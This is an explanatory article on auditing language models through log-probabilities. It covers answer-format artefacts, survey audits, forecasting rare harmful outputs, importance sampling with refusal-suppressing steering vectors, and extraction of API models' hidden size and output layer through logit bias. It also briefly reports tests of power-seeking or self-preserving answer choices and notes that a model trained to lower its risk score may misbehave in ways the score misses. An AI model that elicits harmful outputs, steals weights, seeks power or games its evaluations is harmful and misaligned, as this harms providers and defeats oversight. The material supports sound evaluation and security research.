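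Option letters avoid most of this, but evaluators may still need to add up the probabilities of a short label's different spellings. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a system for detecting errors in image descriptions, does this for "True" and "False".

The answer letter also has to appear at the position the evaluator reads. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a model recorded as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. It scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers and 75.8% when Verma compared letter probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples. When Verma compared them at the first position after a chat template, the score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the template did not reliably make the letter the first token. The gap between written answers and letters read after a template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and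 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no standard correction exists.

### Small models and the position of the answer

A model has to learn to match a letter to an option, and many small models have not. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. One of their tests asks the model to choose between a correct answer and a fabricated one, and its published version always lists the correct answer first. When answering by letter, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the order reversed. Full-text scoring gave it 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model was choosing the first listed option almost every time, so an auditor who scored letters in the published order would have reported a nearly perfect result.

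The format can also reverse the measured effect of changing a model. Abbas and colleagues compressed SmolLM2-1.7B by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. On the same test, its accuracy rose 9.8 points under length-normalised full-text scoring but fell 13.6 points with option letters. Averaging the letter results over both option orders still gave a drop of 7.3 points, so position explains only part of the disagreement.

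Option letters sometimes work better than full-text scoring. In the same study, four of the eight models did better with letters on a set of school science questions. Qian and colleagues compared how reliably different formats track a model's progress during training. With 13 two-billion-parameter models trained on Finnish or Norwegian, full-text scoring won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and option letters won 20% of theirs. With three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Three models are too few to show at what size letters become the better choice, but the shift fits the explanation that larger models have learned the format.

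### Opinion surveys

Survey audits use letter probabilities for questions that have no correct answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They converted the letters' log-probabilities into probabilities, left out the "Refused" option, which they measured separately, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They called the result the model's opinion distribution and compared it with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

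Their measure of similarity allows for the order of the answers, so "A great deal" counts as closer to "A fair amount" than to "Not at all". For a question with *N* answers, it is:

$$\text{alignment}=1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. An alignment of 1 means the distributions are identical. The final score is the average alignment over all questions.

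The models matched the US public about as poorly as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. For example, the base model davinci matched conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774) almost equally. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, and the drop was larger for conservatives (to 0.683) than for liberals (to 0.721). All the models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

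Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubted that such numbers describe opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly population survey. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter "A", whatever answer it stood for. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer favoured "A" especially strongly.

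An invented example shows how this bias affects an alignment score. Suppose 50% of the public answers "A great deal", 30% "A fair amount", 15% "Not too much" and 5% "Not at all". Regardless of the question, a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer labelled "A" and 0.1 to each of the others. Its alignment is 0.917 with the answers in the usual order and 0.45 with the order reversed. If its probabilities are averaged over all possible orders, each answer gets 0.25 and the alignment is 0.75.

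Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged this way for every question, capping the number of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but most came no closer to the census data. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

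A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like the group whose members disagree most with each other. In the Pew polls, the groups closest to an even spread include people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, which are the groups Santurkar and colleagues found the base models matched best. People over 65 and widowed people are among the furthest from an even spread. Evenly spread answers are therefore a convincing alternative explanation for the base models' results, but a weaker one for larger chat models, since Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models did not fit the pattern until the researchers averaged over answer orders.

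Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options as a check and reported that their results held. Such a check can show that a ranking of groups is stable, but not that it reflects opinions, because a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options also produces a stable ranking.

### The first token and the written answer

Both survey studies read only the answer letters and ignored the text the models would have written next. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the letters with the written replies in *My Answer is C*, using six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 of the Pew questions, shuffled the options ten times and trained a classifier to identify the option given in each written reply.

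With the smallest Llama 2 model, the most probable letter and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases. Some replies opened with a phrase like "Sure", and others were refusals. For the largest Llama 2 model, the rate fell to 13.3%. The results on MMLU show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
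| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, accuracy measured from the first token's letter probabilities is only 6 points away from accuracy measured from the written answers, but the two methods give different answers to about half the questions. The model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" category when it wrote its answers. The letter probabilities still produced a score for that category, so an auditor reading only those would have missed the refusals.

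Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch between first-token and written answers in most models but did not remove it, and showing the desired format could make it worse. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave "C" for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were more evenly spread.

These models are old, and the largest already had much lower mismatch rates, so an auditor should measure the rate for each new model instead of relying on these figures. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up that changed the prompts in other ways, again found written answers more stable than first-token readings, except in a Mistral model whose first-token answers mostly matched its written ones.

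Written answers need a scoring rule too, and the choice of rule can matter just as much. Verma took one set of mathematics answers from Qwen3-8B and applied three rules for finding the final number in each. The model's accuracy was 90.4%, 87.9% or 54.6%, depending on the rule.

### Scoring a sentence or asking about it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) also defends probabilities, but against a different alternative, which is asking the model about them. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", which tests directly whether a model has learned that the verb should be plural. They then put the same words in a prompt that asked, "What word is most likely to come next?" If asking worked perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

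The researchers compared scoring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model questions. They tested six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. In one task, the model had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Direct scoring generally did as well as asking or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. A model that fails when asked about a rule of grammar may therefore still follow the rule in its predictions.

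Hu and Levy's findings do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because Hu and Levy did not test whether a probability matches the text a user would receive. They read probabilities in both conditions, including those of "Yes" and "No" when they asked a question. Direct scoring is the right way to find out what a model has learned about language, as in the dialect study, where the adjectives continued a sentence. To find out what users will read, auditors need written answers. Option-letter scoring combines a question with a probability reading, so the model may not handle the question format, and the letter may not match the reply.

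### Answers that follow reasoning

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes a reasoning model's overall answer probability, the average over all the reasoning texts it could have produced, as:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a reasoning text and *y* is the answer. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because there are too many possible reasoning texts. Skipping the reasoning and reading the letter's probability directly gives a different quantity, the probability that the model would give that answer without reasoning first.

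Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning texts lead it to give "A" a probability of 0.99, and the other 30% lead it to give "A" a probability of 0.01. The true probability of "A" is 0.696, but the probability read after any one text is either 0.99 or 0.01. Reading the exact log-probability instead of noting the letter removes only about 5% of the variance, because almost all the randomness comes from which reasoning text is sampled.

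Researchers estimate the average by sampling. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning texts from 16 open-weight models at several points and generated many continuations from each. In one example, most continuations from an early point led to the answer 12, while most from a later point in the same text led to 18. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models that got mathematics problems wrong had rarely been committed to their wrong answer from the start. A reading taken before the reasoning can therefore miss the model's final answer.

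Answer probabilities read after a model has reasoned have a different fault, which is that they can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested how well these probabilities separate the two in models that answer questions about images. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On a set of visual mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probabilities scored 0.432 without reasoning. The version trained to reason got more answers right, 80.3% against 63.6%, but its answer probabilities scored 0.011, barely better than chance.

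This happens because the reasoning has usually stated the answer already, and the final tokens mostly repeat it. To test this explanation, the researchers masked every mention of the answer in reasoning texts that a model had written for another set of image questions. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model got without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

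Sampling ten complete replies and measuring how many agree performed better. For the reasoning model, this method's score rose on three of the four datasets, including from 0.345 to 0.767 on the visual mathematics problems. It fell on the fourth, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog. The method needs no access to probabilities, but it requires ten full replies per question.

Evaluation software written for short answers can also cut a reasoning model off before it answers. Verma found that Qwen3-8B, limited to 256 tokens, used them all on reasoning and scored 8.4% on school mathematics problems. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of environmental decisions, had the same problem with two reasoning models, and about 95% of the replies contained no usable answer. Reading the probabilities of the options instead only partly fixed this. Letting the models finish and then asking for the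 chosen option in a fixed format produced usable answers at least 96% of the time.

First-token scoring is still used. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tells three small models to output only a letter, then reads the logits of "A" to "D" at the end of the prompt. Some studies have to mix methods because they cannot get probabilities from the closed models they test. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, scores open-weight models by the length-normalised log-probability of each answer and closed models by the text they write. Part of any gap between the two groups may therefore come from the difference in scoring.

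## Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose a model misbehaves on one query in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 queries has about a 99% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.999999 to the power of 10,000 is 0.990), but it should appear about ten times in ten million uses. If the auditor sees no occurrences in 10,000 samples, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 3,000 cases in ten million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million samples with no occurrences.

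Small tests miss a lot of harmful behaviour in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

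### What exact probabilities save

On an ordinary benchmark, log-probabilities save a known amount of sampling. For *n* questions with *K* sampled answers each, Miller's two sources of variance combine as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nK}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Exact probabilities remove the second term, the randomness of the answers. If *p* varies evenly between 0 and 1, the savings are:

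| Answers sampled per question | Variance × *n* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | – |
| 2 | 0.167 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.111 | 56% |
| None (exact probability) | 0.083 | 67% |

With 1,000 questions, using exact probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question cuts the standard error from 1.6 to 0.9 percentage points. Matching that with sampled answers would take 3,000 questions. Charnock and colleagues list this saving as a benefit of giving evaluators log-probabilities. An auditor who compares two models on the same questions can save more by analysing the difference on each question. If the two models' probabilities have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

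For rare behaviour, exact probabilities can save all of the sampling or none of it, depending on how the behaviour is spread across queries. If every query has the same one-in-a-million chance *p* of triggering the behaviour, a single exact probability gives the rate. But if one query in a million triggers it every time and the rest never do, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for every query, and exact probabilities save nothing because the auditor still has to find the right query. Most real behaviour lies between these extremes, so a forecast works only if the small probabilities on common queries help predict the larger ones on rare queries.

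### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that they often do. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour, and they approximated it in three ways.

The main method was to write a target sentence containing the harmful information and use prompt scoring to compute its probability after each query. An eight-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a probability of 2.6 in a million. An auditor would have to sample about 390,000 replies to see it once on average, but can compute its probability in a single pass through the model.

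The second method was to measure the probability of one informative keyword, given the query and the start of the target sentence. This gives larger probabilities, but it assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. The third was to sample many replies and count those containing the keyword. This is closest to the real question but takes much more compute.

To forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

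$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the share of queries scoring above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values. It holds when the maximum of many scores tends towards a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that such maxima can approach. The researchers give an informal argument for expecting this shape, but the main evidence is that it fits. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries is the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

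$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the line predicts that it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | Score *ψ* | Highest expected probability | As odds |
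|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 10⁻³·³⁸ | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.76 | 10⁻²·⁵³ | 1 in 340 |

An auditor with 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful replies, but a million queries are forecast to include one that produces a harmful reply about once in 340 attempts.

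### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers discarded any that already contained the keyword. They scored the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, then used small random subsets to predict the results for much larger ones. For comparison, they also forecast by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

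| Forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. The second row uses keyword probabilities, and the other rows use the probability of the full target sentence. The chance of at least one target output can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a target output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

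For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that share and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error in predicting the worst of 10,000 queries fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, omits the average error and reports a more favourable result, that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude.

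The researchers also forecast how often system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a two-option question. Their predictions of the maximum probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 0.5. In those cases, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. These are also option-letter probabilities, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

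None of these tests reached the scale of a real deployment. The largest had 500,000 queries, because simulating millions or billions would have cost too much.

### A sentence is not a behaviour

The probability of a target sentence is at best a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, since the model can give the same information in many other words. If a thousand wordings are equally likely, the probability of one of them understates the risk a thousandfold. The gap can differ between models, so a model with a lower probability for one sentence isn't necessarily safer. In a reasoning model, even the probability of that one sentence is an average over the reasoning that could come before it.

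Jones and colleagues checked their method against replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. The highest probabilities again often followed the expected line. When the highest probability exceeded 0.5 only in the larger set of queries, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't an artefact of scoring one sentence. But the check counted keywords, which can also appear in harmless replies.

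Scores based on the first token can miss even more. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, told a model to keep a password secret and scored each attack by the probability that the reply would begin with the password. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model, 388 revealed the password, 170 of them only after the first token.

### When the queries are unrepresentative

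Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers can break this assumption by adapting to the model, and ordinary users by finding new uses for it. Even a random sample from the right distribution may contain no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the other 2,050.

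Their analysis splits the error into three parts. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail, which the method assumes is straight, can make it too high or too low. Missing a kind of query in the evaluation makes it too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, which fits the first effect, but the WildChat results show that auditors can't rely on overestimation as a safety margin.

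Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The remedy is for developers rather than auditors, and they warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may misbehave in ways the score does not measure.

Fitting a line to ten points is also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of four models' replies and estimated the shape of the upper tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the shape parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009, although the pilot had used 100 extreme values per condition and passed a standard test of fit. Jones and colleagues need fewer points because they assume the tail's shape instead of estimating it, but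 ten points would be too few to reveal a wrong assumption. Zhou's larger samples offer some support for the assumption, since the tails were close to the Gumbel type after a logit transformation, but those were tails of toxicity scores, not of elicitation probabilities.

The chance of a harmful reply also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to craft attacks. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to elicit one. An auditor who scores only one version of each request could therefore miss most of the risk. But the 25 versions of a request are related, so they do not count as 25 independent queries. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a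 reading test with many questions about each passage.

### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by drawing from a different distribution *q*, in which the behaviour is common, and correcting for the difference. If *p* is the original distribution and *h* is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, then:

$$P(\text{behaviour})=E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

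Suppose an altered model gives 100 harmful replies in 1,000 samples, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to give each of them. These 1,000 samples give an estimated harmful reply rate for the original model of 100/1,000 divided by 100,000, or one in a million. This correction needs the probability of every sampled reply under both models, so it depends on log-probabilities.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this to rare inputs by estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They set the temperature to zero, so each input either produces the token or doesn't, and exact output probabilities don't reduce the number of samples needed. They tested transformers with one, two or four layers on random strings of tokens, and used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true rates,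 which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, favouring input tokens that raised the target's logit. A third recorded the model's final internal activations, split each into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, treating them as independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into as many as 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a need for the activation method, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

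Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this failure is common. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, while the activation method tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before comparing them, which an auditor could not do. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies their probabilities. It often did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but when underestimates were penalised much more, the older activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

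Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on outputs to estimate the chance of any harmful reply, not just one specific sentence. They add a vector to the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample replies from this altered version, have another model judge them and reweight the results. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But that comparison can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, so an estimate of one in a million rests mostly on the theory. The judge can also make mistakes, and the researchers did not test reasoning models.

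*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", and later work in 2026 mostly tries to make the rare event easier to reach. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that some earlier methods need examples of the behaviour before they can start, and finding those can be as hard as the original problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than building a second one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

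Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models. They suggest that a future version might need only the ability to write the start of a reply and read the output logits, but providers of hosted models rarely allow this either.

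## How logits exposed model secrets and APIs were restricted

Auditors used to get more information from hosted models than they do now. Until 2023, OpenAI's API could score text that the user supplied. Until March 2024, users could control which tokens appeared in its lists of log-probabilities. OpenAI removed that control after researchers warned that outsiders could use it to measure a model's internal width and copy part of its weights.

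### Why logits reveal a model's width

Inside a language model, text becomes lists of numbers called hidden vectors. The length of these lists is the model's hidden size, or width. In the last step, the model multiplies the final hidden vector *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, its output layer, to get a logit for every token:

$$z=Wh$$

*W* has a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden vector. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so it computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently.

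A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows the consequence. Suppose its output layer is:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit of "Yes" is then the first hidden number and the logit of "No" is the second. "Perhaps" gets their sum and "Unsure" gets their difference. Three prompts might produce these values:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Yes | No | Perhaps | Unsure |
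|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that row C is twice row A minus row B in every column. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of rows A and B. Since more prompts never produce a third independent row, the hidden size must be two. The model's outputs all lie on a plane in four-dimensional space.

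With a real model, the outsider collects thousands of rows and counts the independent ones. Rounding errors make every row look slightly independent, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the rows vary in each direction. The variation drops sharply once the number of directions passes the hidden size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open-weight models and came within one of the official hidden size for five. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

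APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the two differ only by a constant within each row, so subtracting the row's average from each entry removes the difference. Row A becomes 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −0.75. When rows B and C are adjusted in the same way, row C is still twice row A minus row B. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that a model's probabilities are confined in the same way as its logits.

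An outsider can also use the rows to recover *W*, but only partly. Doubling the first column of *W* and halving the first number of every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged, so the outsider can find the plane but not the exact numbers in *W*.

### What the two teams extracted

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias, which Hofmann and colleagues used to restrict GPT-4 to 37 adjectives. A bias can lift any token into the top five, so a user could recover the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary by repeating a query with different biases.

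Carlini and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got OpenAI's permission to test this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
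| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. To keep the weights secure, the team did not carry out the extractions whose costs are marked as estimates. For ada and babbage, the extracted layers matched the real ones with a typical error below 0.001, after allowing for the ambiguity. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but the team had no advance permission to extract anything from it.

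Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that such an extraction would cost less than $1,000. The variation in the outputs dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because faulty outputs can only raise the count and hidden sizes are usually powers of two. From this they inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with that hidden size.

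This guess is much less certain than Carlini and colleagues' results, because OpenAI has not confirmed it and the rule about powers of two has exceptions, such as OpenAI's babbage-002, which has a hidden size of 1,536. The model could also have far more than 7 billion parameters if it activates only some of them for each token.

Both teams recovered only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the output layer has about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers, which are not simple matrix multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the outputs can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last.

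When logits reveal a model's width, the provider mainly loses a trade secret, because competitors can use the width to estimate the model's size. Probabilities can also help people imitate a model or reconstruct its hidden prompts. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that probabilities can reveal details of an image unrelated to the question asked.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

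Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities.

OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their programs stopped working. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user explained that a bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities the API returned. The user had been giving chosen tokens a bias of 100 so that only those tokens would appear in the list of log-probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues had relied on the same technique, so the change also stopped their method from working on GPT-4.

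In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top 5, which partly offset the restriction. Most of the 37 adjectives would still usually be missing from the longer list.

OpenAI had already blocked prompt scoring in 2023. Its API had an "echo" option that repeated the user's prompt in the output, and users who combined it with log-probabilities could get the score of every token in the prompt. Carlini and colleagues cite OpenAI's block on this combination as a precedent for the change they proposed.

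Their other suggestions would affect auditors differently. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the extraction without changing the log-probabilities. It could also add random noise to the logits, but enough noise to hide the structure might also hide a small difference between two applicants. Or it could make the model look wider than it is. The team made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768 by adding random numbers to its hidden vectors. This would mislead anyone who uses the apparent width to check which model an API serves.

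Removing logit bias would have been enough to prevent the extraction. Removing only log-probabilities would not, because Carlini and colleagues could still recover the logits from how the bias changed the text, at about ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that returns top-k log-probabilities but doesn't offer logit bias, and Anthropic, which never offered it, was not vulnerable. The extraction papers therefore give good reason to restrict logit bias, but little reason to withhold the top 20 log-probabilities from auditors.

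### The same structure as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues describe the leak as a feature that providers might choose to keep, because the plane on which a model's outputs lie also identifies the model. Suppose a host claims to serve the toy model but returns logits of 2, 1, 3 and 0. When the toy model gives "Yes" a 2 and "No" a 1, it always gives "Unsure" a 1, so the output must have come from a different model. An auditor can run this check without knowing the prompt or any hidden instructions in it.

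The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-70M, an open-weight model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted that copy's plane but not the planes of the copies saved just before and after it.

An auditor who records both the logits and the plane over time can also narrow down what has changed:

| Change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
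| Neither changes | No update |
| Logits change, plane stays the same | New hidden prompt, or training that left the output layer alone |
| Plane changes by a small, structured correction | LoRA, a cheap form of further training |
| Plane changes in other ways | Further training of the whole model |

The second row is especially useful for an auditor who suspects a new system prompt, because a prompt cannot alter the output layer. But further training could produce the same result, so the test cannot prove that the operator changed the prompt. The third row is still a proposal, since Finlayson and colleagues left the method for detecting LoRA to future work. All of these checks need log-probabilities for far more tokens than a top-20 list contains. Chauvin and colleagues' method of tracking log-probabilities, covered in a later section, works with short lists but cannot tell one kind of change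 from another.

A dishonest host can also evade the signature by training a copied model slightly further, which moves the plane. Someone who already knows another model's plane could also invent outputs that lie on it.

A finer signature, an ellipsoid within the plane, would be much harder to fake. In many models, a step just before the output layer scales every hidden vector to the same length, which puts the vectors on a sphere. The output layer stretches this sphere into the ellipsoid, as *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* explains. For a hidden size of 4,096, about 4,096 full outputs are enough to find the plane, but fitting the ellipsoid directly would take millions, because it has about 8.4 million unknown numbers and each output supplies only one equation. The provider can calculate the ellipsoid from the weights, but an outside auditor would probably need the provider's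 help to use it.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits of this transparency outweigh the harm, since a competitor learns little from the hidden size. For closed models, whether that is true depends on how much the secret is worth to the provider. The case is much stronger for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights. A company hosting an unmodified copy has no hidden size or output layer to protect, and its customers have good reason to check that they are getting the model they chose.

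### Who returns log-probabilities in late 2026

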